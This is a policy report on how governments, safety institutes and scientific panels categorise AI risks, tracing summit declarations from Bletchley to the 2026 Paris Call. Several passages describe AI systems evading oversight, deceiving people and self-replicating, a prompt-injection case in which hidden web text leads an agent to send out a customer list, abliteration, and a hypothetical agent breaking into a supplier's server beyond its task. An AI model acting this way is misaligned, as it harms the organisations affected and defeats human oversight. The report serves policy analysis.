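# Malicious Use, Malfunction and Systemic Risk: How Governments and International Bodies Group the Risks of AI

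## Who groups AI risks, and what the groups are for

Governments and international bodies sort the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into a few groups. Since 2023 the most common scheme has had three groups. Malicious use means people deliberately causing harm with AI, for example through fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions occur when an AI system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended. Systemic risks, such as job losses from automation, come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; from here on, "the Report") uses this scheme. It classifies loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction.

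The schemes mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The term excludes a chess program but, as Bengio and colleagues use it, includes a model that predicts the structure of many classes of biological molecule, because researchers can adapt such a model to many other jobs. Frontier AI is a narrower term. Governments adopted it in 2023 for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. Because the most advanced models change over time, the products that a policy on frontier AI covers can change even if its wording does not.

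### Summits, institutes and panels

Government summits on AI produce declarations. The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones met in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and India (February 2026). Delegations negotiate the text, and a government can decline to sign it, as UKAuthority reported of the UK and the US in February 2025. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration is a political statement with no legal force. The signatories resolved to cooperate and to build risk-based policies at home, which they expected to differ with national law and circumstances. They also recognised that countries might make their own "classifications and categorisations of risk". They encouraged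 companies to be open about their safety plans but did not require it.

National AI safety institutes test models. The UK launched the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers told Parliament its job was to build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. Ten members formed an international network in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India took part at Bletchley but are not among them. The network's first joint guidance, which the UK institute explains in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and find out the most a model can do. It advises outside testers and creates no duties for developers.

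The American institute depends on the consent of the companies it tests. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent agency, NIST, which sets technical standards, says on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre will make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

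International scientific panels summarise evidence. The Report is the oldest of these efforts and grew out of the Bletchley summit, whose host commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, which includes no policy recommendations and does not represent the views of the governments that support the Report. Its administration is less independent, because the UK institute, a government testing body, supplies part of the secretariat.

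The United Nations has since set up a second panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its Preliminary Report, published in July 2026, lists findings in seven domains, among them economic implications, child safety, and human rights, information and democracy (UN, 2026). These domains group AI's effects by the part of life they touch and include benefits as well as harms, whereas the Report groups harms by how they arise. A forged video that a campaign circulates before an election is malicious use in the Report, but would most naturally fall under information and democracy in the UN scheme. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so different leadership cannot explain the different headings.

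### What a category decides

None of these bodies can compel a company, but their categories have practical effects when a government uses them to assign work. The clearest case is from February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) set out which problems the institute would and would not handle.

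Kyle assigned bias to separate programmes in the technology department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on fraud and child sexual abuse. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government also said it planned to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on scientific abilities of models that could be used for weapons as well as medicine. So if one model gave both discriminatory advice on hiring and useful advice on a nerve agent, a fairness programme would address the first problem and security scientists would test for the second.

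It was less clear where loss of control fit. Fortune (2025) concluded from the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be working on the danger of AI "running amok". Kyle's letter, dated 24 February, suggests otherwise. Citing the Report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. The letter is better evidence of the government's intention than a reporter's interpretation of the institute's new name. However, Kyle named one partner for work on crime and another for weapons science, and did not name one for loss of control.

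In the EU, a category can also trigger legal duties. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while the Report uses the term for the effects of widespread deployment. AI help with a large cyberattack can therefore count as a systemic risk in EU law and as malicious use in the Report.

### Accident, misuse and structure

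The official groups resemble an older academic split. By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division left out a great deal because it covers only the last step before the harm, when someone misuses a system or the system fails. The remedies then also address only that step, by punishing bad actors and improving the engineering.

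Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, the risk of harm from the incentives and conditions that technology creates, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. They illustrated it with the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. This helped to bring about a war that many of them saw as defensive, even though no train malfunctioned. Their example for AI was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and war could result without the use of autonomous weapons.

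Incentives also affect the safety of AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped a little, but they would have been under the same pressure.

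As a rough test for telling these cases apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would, accident or misuse is a good description. If another actor under the same pressure would probably do the same thing, the cause is structural. The Uber crash is partly both, which is a problem for any scheme that assigns each event to one group. "Misuse" is the wrong word for a developer who knowingly leaves out a safeguard without intending harm, but "accident" understates the developer's responsibility. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse.

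Malicious use in the Report corresponds closely to misuse, and malfunction to accident. Systemic risk covers only part of structural risk. Both categories include the displacement of workers, but the Report has no group for the kind of pressure that led Uber's engineers to disable a brake. It discusses such pressure among the difficulties of managing risk.

### One leader or several

How much any group of risks matters depends partly on how AI development unfolds, and two pictures of it have shaped the debate.

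In one scenario, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made widely known, a single project pulls far ahead. Its system becomes able to speed up research on its own successors, and the project gains a lead that nobody can close. Outsiders then have no comparable system to misuse, and rivals have no means of checking the leader. The outcome depends mainly on the leading system's goals. If they differ from those of its makers, nothing of similar strength exists to stop it. The project's own managers could still misuse the system for private ends, but few people would be in a position to do so.

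In the other picture, several firms and states advance in steps and stay fairly close together. Capable systems reach many users, some as downloadable models that the developer cannot recall, which brings more opportunities for misuse and more accidents. Developers also compete, and whatever one does to raise its chance of winning lowers everyone else's. Each has reason to ignore this effect on the others, so together they spend more on speed, and accept more danger, than they would if they decided jointly. Human control can fail here as well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the US to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed.

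The two pictures differ mainly over how large the jumps in capability are and how fast followers catch up. So far the record looks more like the second. Bengio and colleagues list twelve examples of general-purpose language systems, whose developers come from the US, China, France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland. This spread may not last. They consider it plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research. Such an acceleration could turn a narrow lead into a wide one.

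### The question and the dates

Between 2023 and 2026, official bodies gave different amounts of attention to malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, and the balance changed over time. Officials may have followed observed progress in AI, giving most weight to the dangers they could already measure. They may have settled on what states with different interests could all accept. Or some of them may have deliberately avoided claims about loss of control. Each explanation could account for part of the pattern.

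The main events run as follows.

- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration. The UK launches the first AI safety institute and commissions the Report.
- May 2024: The Report's interim edition appears and goes before the Seoul summit. The network of institutes forms in the same year.
- 29 January 2025: The UK government publishes the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), ahead of the Paris summit.
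- 14 February 2025: The UK institute exchanges "Safety" for "Security" in its name.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announces in a US Department of Commerce statement (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- December 2025: The network drops "safety" from its name as well, as the UK government announces in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
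- 3 February 2026: The second full edition appears, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), shortly before India's summit.
- July 2026: The UN panel issues its Preliminary Report, and governments discuss it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.
- August 2026: The White House finalises a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but does not release it, as CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
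- September 2026: After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asks companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report the start of a US–China dialogue on AI.
- November 2026: Two former officials tell the Associated Press that the US centre, by now under its third name, has been told to report informally to the White House.
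- December 2026: The UN panel's first comprehensive report is still to come, in 2027.

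## What governments agreed at the AI summits

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed in November 2023, discusses risk in two separate passages. One covers AI already used in housing, employment, education, health care and the justice system, and the other covers frontier AI. The signatories sounded more certain about the everyday harms but promised more work on the frontier ones.

### The wording at Bletchley

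In the text that the UK government published, the signatories wrote that everyday AI "poses significant risks". They listed issues that needed attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection. They also noted that AI able to manipulate content or generate deceptive content might bring unforeseen risks. They called all of these issues critically important, but the only step they took in this passage was to welcome the work of existing international bodies.

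The signatories were more tentative about frontier AI, writing that substantial risks "may arise" from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting a system to do what people intend. They attributed both dangers partly to the fact that developers do not fully understand, and so struggle to predict, what their most advanced models can do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier models would amplify disinformation. They accepted that the strongest models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

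The signatories set an agenda for addressing frontier risks. Alongside their national policies, they planned to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and develop ways of testing models. They also gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration uses more certain language about bias and privacy, but the work the signatories planned gives priority to misuse and control.

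"Issues of control" is loose enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that nobody can switch off. The signatories did not describe how either problem would come about. The declaration does not mention an AI takeover, human extinction or a system that resists its overseers, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop. It is slightly more specific about misuse, which a reader can connect with hacking and biology. EU lawmakers later used the phrase about control in the AI Act.

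### What the British hosts had written

The UK government's scope note for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), used blunter terms and limited the meeting to two categories, misuse risks and loss of control risks. Under misuse, it warned that a bad actor might get new help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, or with interfering in a critical system, and that people could die. It gave loss of control one line, on risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", which describes what developers would want from such systems but not what might go wrong.

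In the same note, the host announced before the summit that it would leave misinformation, discrimination and mass automation off the agenda. Officials wrote that they did not want to minimise these wider risks, but thought countries should handle them through national policy and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe. The meeting was small, with about 100 participants.

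The UK government published a longer discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists it with two other preparatory papers, one that drew on intelligence assessments to forecast the security risks of generative AI up to 2025 and one that set out scenarios for AI up to 2030. The discussion paper did not state government policy. Outside reviewers commented on it without endorsing it. They ranged from Paul Christiano, known for research on alignment, to Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

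The discussion paper sorted risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The groups overlapped in places. False information went under societal harms when models spread it by accident and under misuse when someone spread it on purpose. The paper listed bias under societal harms but noted that it could also be seen as an alignment problem, because a biased system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. A separate list covered conditions that could worsen several risks at once, such as weak safety standards and competition between developers.

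They described two routes to loss of control. In one, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better, until taking those decisions back becomes very difficult. In the other, AI systems act to increase their own influence. They argued that the second route requires a system that is both disposed to reduce human control and capable of doing so despite countermeasures.

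A system's disposition to escape human control could come from unintended goals or from a person who gave it that aim. The signatories at Bletchley put deliberate acts under misuse and unintended ones under control, but someone who deliberately builds a system to escape human control belongs in both groups.

The paper had little evidence about the models of 2023 under either heading. On misuse, it described current systems as having a limited effect on biological and chemical security, and as giving hackers limited help because the systems often made things up. It predicted that this would change, and that frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers.

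The writers reported early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. However, no system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet without help, and AI agents often got stuck in loops. The writers called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and noted that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility.

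On the first day of the summit, delegates divided into eight roundtables, four of them on risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises each roundtable, current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. They posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight.

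The same group thought the evidence too weak to rule out an existential threat from future models. It therefore raised the option of restricting or even pausing some parts of frontier development, but the declaration included neither idea.

The roundtable on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, and called the risks to the public significant. The roundtable on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, described known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It applied "existential" to harms already under way and meant the survival of institutions. Another group that day was referring to human survival when it declined to call current models an existential risk.

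These summaries are weaker evidence of what governments believed than the declaration is, because the UK published them as chair of the summit, after going over the points with the chair of each roundtable, and they do not record which delegation held which view. In its summary of the whole event, the UK reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Loss of control appears throughout the UK's own papers, but the declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had to accept, uses the milder phrase "issues of control".

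CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit had brought long-term AI risks to the forefront of the safety debate. On the second day, a smaller group discussed model testing with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU in that session, but not China.

### Seoul names evasion of oversight

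Ministers were much more specific when they met again at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. In it, ministers wrote that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Because the assistance must be meaningful, a model that only repeats what a library already holds would not qualify.

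Ministers then described a severe risk that comes from the system itself, its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Their examples of evasion were a system getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The British discussion paper described a similar risk, but said a system would need both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control. Because ministers joined the two with "or", a test that found either a capability or a propensity could count as a warning.

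In the Seoul statement, ministers also named "misalignment", alongside misuse, as something they had to prevent. They asked for more empirical data on systems that can act with a high degree of independence. They did not describe what would happen after a system evaded oversight, whether a local accident or something permanent.

Ministers wrote of "severe" risks and dropped the word "catastrophic", which the Bletchley Declaration had used. The statement does not mention cyberattacks or disinformation, both prominent in 2023. It covers wider social effects mainly by setting aims, such as training workers, narrowing digital divides between and within countries, and encouraging developers to consider how much energy their systems use.

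The ministers' most practical promise was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

Brazil, China and Ireland agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are listed only in the Seoul statement. A day before the ministers, leaders of a smaller group, which the Australian government puts at ten countries and the EU, agreed a separate Seoul Declaration. The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and welcomed a plan for cooperation on safety science (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

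### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 does not mention misuse, misalignment, weapons or human control over AI systems, and it does not return to the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. It lists "safe" as one of seven qualities that AI should have. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

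Most of the statement covers matters that the British host had left to other forums in 2023. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration and reduce inequalities in access to AI. They supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track its effect on energy. They described this as the first summit discussion of AI and energy, although ministers in Seoul had already touched on developers' energy use. In the Report's terms, the Paris summit was largely about systemic risk, though the signatories presented many of these subjects as opportunities.

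The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories to the Paris AI summit agreement has 60 entries, made up of 58 states (counting the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the US and the UK did not. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the UK said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security.

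The next summit took place in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026, and its declaration appeared two days after it closed. Bhavsar (*AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026) counted 88 endorsers, including the US, China, the EU and the UK. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later figure of 91. Both totals include international organisations, so the number of countries is somewhat lower. The declaration is nonbinding (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

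Governments opened the New Delhi text with a principle of welfare and happiness for all. They organised the rest under seven pillars, which the newspaper Greater Kashmir lists. These cover wider access to AI resources, growth that benefits society, social empowerment, people's skills, scientific uses of AI, security and trust, and making systems more efficient and resilient. None of the pillars' names mentions misuse or loss of control. The nearest is "secure and trusted AI", which could cover anything from protecting a hospital's data to testing whether a model deceives its operators. The headings are better evidence of the governments' priorities than of which dangers they would have acknowledged if asked.

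### The Paris Call

Control of AI returned to joint texts in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal outside the summit series. Its purpose is to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, and it launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The appeal refers to recent cases in which capable systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, and they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

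Seven weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which cites that appeal. Despite its similar name, the Call has little in common with the Paris summit statement of February 2025. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would concentrate on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but would also cover "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The terms "autonomy" and "loss of control" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration.

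This time the signatories also set out what developers should do. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose full text the Dutch government published, commits developers to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, both during training and while a company uses it internally. A company could otherwise run a dangerous model internally for months before any release. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to models that others have already downloaded. For those, the signatories acknowledged the risk from people who strip out safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They did not say how to prevent this, and they wanted to preserve the benefits of downloadable models.

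The signatories also promised that governments and companies would share reports of serious "cyber and AI control incidents" and of warning signs that come before serious harm. Governments would offer confidential channels to employees who raise concerns. Outside evaluators would examine models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer could argue that a test is neither. The signatories set no dates for any of this, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

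The signatories used "systemic risks" twice without defining the term. They wanted rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and protection for whistleblowers who report such risks. The context suggests they meant large harms that spread quickly from one system or country to another. This differs considerably from the Report's sense, in which a slow loss of jobs would be a typical example. The Call does not mention bias, employment or the environment, which featured in the earlier summit texts.

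It is not entirely clear who signed the Call on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio for the research organisation LawZero. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the civil-society signatories and one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian version describes the Call as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company.

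The wording also differs slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the French presidency's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas where signatories agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The omission matters because verification would mean checking that developers do what they have promised. The commitments do not include a body that would do the checking.

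### The texts compared

| Text and date | Malicious use | Control | Systemic harm | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "intentional misuse"; concern over cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bias, fairness and privacy, in a separate passage | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
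| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Ability or tendency "to evade human oversight"; "misalignment" | Digital divides, workers' skills, energy use | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | None | Jobs, energy, inequality, market concentration, information integrity | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or the UK |
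| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None in the seven headings | None in the seven headings | Headings on access to AI, social empowerment and skills | 88 countries and organisations, later 91, including the US, China, the EU and the UK |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "dangerous misuse", including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" | "cascading systemic risks", undefined | Nine states and nine companies in the Dutch version; six states, ten companies and four civil-society signatories in the Canadian one |

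The language on loss of control became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, disappeared from the Paris summit statement, and returned in the Paris Call in stronger terms than before. Language on misuse followed much the same course. Because the Paris summit statement also left out bioweapons and cyberattacks, its omission of control is hard to read as a judgement about loss of control in particular.

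Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have the endorsement of both the US and China. China is absent from the two texts with the most specific wording on control, the Seoul statement and the Paris Call, and the US is also absent from the Paris Call. The five texts are too few, and their hosts and purposes too varied, to show that detailed wording deters countries from signing. The US and the UK did not endorse the Paris summit statement, even though it contains almost no detail on these dangers. The US and China both accepted a sentence on control in the Bletchley Declaration, though a vague one.

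Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands are on the lists of signatories for Bletchley, Seoul and both Paris texts. Britain is missing only from the list for the Paris summit of February 2025. Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched the September appeal, did not sign at Bletchley or Seoul and first appear on the list for the Paris summit.

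## The three categories of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, written by scientists, defines the dangers that the summit declarations only name. All three editions use the same three categories, but the risks within those categories have changed, most of all in 2026.

### Definitions and the rule behind them

Bengio and colleagues' definitions in the 2026 edition imply a rule for sorting risks. A risk belongs under malicious use if people "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". It belongs under malfunctions if nobody intends harm but systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". It belongs under systemic risks if the harm is a side effect of many people and firms using AI, which can happen even when every system works as intended. The report never sets out this rule as a procedure, but most of its classifications follow it.

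A hospital could face all three kinds of harm. A criminal might use a language model to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing their passwords, which is malicious use. The hospital's own chatbot might give a patient dangerous advice, which is a malfunction. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. After several years of relying on AI, the doctors might get worse at noticing when the AI's suggestions are wrong, which would be a systemic risk. Early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust outputs without checking them enough.

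The categories depend on how harm arises, regardless of its size. Using a cloned voice to cheat one family out of its savings and engineering a pathogen that kills thousands both count as malicious use. Sorting by cause is sensible if the aim is to find remedies, because different causes call for different remedies. Better testing may prevent a chatbot's mistakes, but it does little for a translator whose clients now use software that works.

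The definition of systemic risk changed slightly between editions of the report. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), traced systemic risks to the "widespread development and adoption" of general-purpose AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), mentioned only widespread deployment. Both editions list copyright as a systemic risk, but it fits the 2024 wording better. Developers copy protected works to train a model before anyone deploys it, and an author could object even if the company never released the model.

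### The risks in each edition

| Category | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
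| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

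The malicious use category has kept roughly the same four risks, though their names have changed. The main addition, in 2025, was chemical weapons. The interim edition's section on "dual-use science", meaning research that can serve harmful as well as useful ends, covered only biology because Bengio found too little scientific work to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. No edition has a section on radiological or nuclear weapons, although the signatories of the Paris Call later named both.

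The malfunctions category has changed more. In the interim edition, "product functionality" was mostly about people misunderstanding what a product can do. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam but ranked much lower when compared only with people who had passed at their first attempt. Some lawyers had already begun to use it in their work, and they faced severe professional consequences when it produced inaccurate citations. The problem was partly that people expected too much of the model. The later editions rename the risk "reliability" and concentrate more on the system's own errors, such as invented facts and faulty computer code. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave new prominence to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision, because an agent can do damage before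 anyone can step in.

The number of systemic risks listed in the report fell from six to two. The only risk that had no section of its own in an earlier edition is the risk to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

The interim edition also had a separate part for "cross-cutting risk factors". Bengio defined a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk factor as a condition that contributes to several risks. One such factor is that developers understand little about how their models work internally. The later editions discuss such factors mainly in their chapters on managing risk.

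### Where the categories overlap

Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". This is true of all three editions, because the writers do not apply the test of intent strictly.

The International AI Safety Report places some deliberate harms under systemic risks. The 2025 edition discusses privacy there, including malicious actors' use of AI to work out sensitive facts about particular people. The interim edition mentions sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people, under both malicious use and privacy. Its section on market concentration includes an attack that floods a widely used AI service with requests until it stops working. The attacker's intent would point to malicious use, but the report discusses the attack under systemic risks because the damage spreads so far only when many organisations depend on one supplier.

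The malicious use category also includes unintended harms. The interim section on cyber offence covered programming assistants that accidentally introduce security holes. The 2026 section on influence and manipulation covers propaganda, but also people's growing dependence on AI, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge can happen without anyone intending it. It also covers sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, though a company that trains a chatbot to please its users may not intend to manipulate them.

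The three categories leave out some risks, including those from military AI. An army that uses AI to choose targets intends to cause harm, yet many governments would reject the label "malicious". This question does not arise in the interim edition because it left out autonomous weapons, which Bengio said other forums covered.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to compare suppliers online. An attacker hides text on a web page instructing any agent that reads it to send the company's customer list to an outside address, and the agent obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is malicious use because the attacker deliberately used an AI system to cause harm, and it is also a malfunction because the agent acted against the company's wishes.

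Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection in a box in the section on reliability, and refer readers to the section on cyberattacks for more on AI systems as targets. In the interim edition, Bengio reproduced a table of product failures that included failure under adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately tries to make the system go wrong. Grouping such cases with malfunctions makes practical sense. Many safeguards against malicious use target the user, for instance by refusing harmful requests or limiting access to vetted users. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have opened an account with the developer. The defence therefore has to be built into the agent or the software around it, and so far it is weak. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a test in which hidden instructions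 made widely used programming agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

If a person who wants to do damage instead orders an AI system to copy itself onto other computers and resist being shut down, the rule points to malicious use. But Bengio and colleagues discuss this case under loss of control, which they class as a malfunction. Bengio did the same in the interim edition, noting that some actors had stated an interest in deliberately developing uncontrolled agents.

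Someone may free an AI system from human control without malicious intent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people may think it desirable to reduce human control, and that others may become so attached to AI systems that they want to lift restrictions on ethical grounds. "Malicious use" does not fit someone who frees a system for its own sake and means no harm. The system does what its user asked, so the user would not call it a malfunction, although the developer would. A single runaway system is not widespread deployment either. Applied strictly, the rule gives this case no clear category.

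The International AI Safety Report sorts these cases by outcome, so any route that ends with a system outside anyone's control goes into the same section. This keeps the evidence together, since a system would need many of the same abilities to evade control whether or not someone had ordered it to. The drawback is that a deliberate act appears under a heading for unintended failures. The British discussion paper of 2023 had the same difficulty.

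An AI agent could also attack a company that nobody told it to attack. Suppose a firm asks an agent to test the security of the firm's network, and the agent finds a password for a supplier's server, breaks in and copies files because this helps it finish the test. Nobody intended the break-in, so under the rule it is a malfunction. To the supplier it would look like an ordinary cyberattack, and the supplier would need the same defences as against a criminal. Much of the evidence about how well AI can carry out such attacks is under malicious use, so a reader interested only in malfunctions could miss it. For example, Bengio and colleagues report there that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

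The case also shows how broad the reliability heading is. The 2026 definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If the firm can switch the agent off, the break-in is a reliability failure, in the same group as a chatbot that invents a legal citation.

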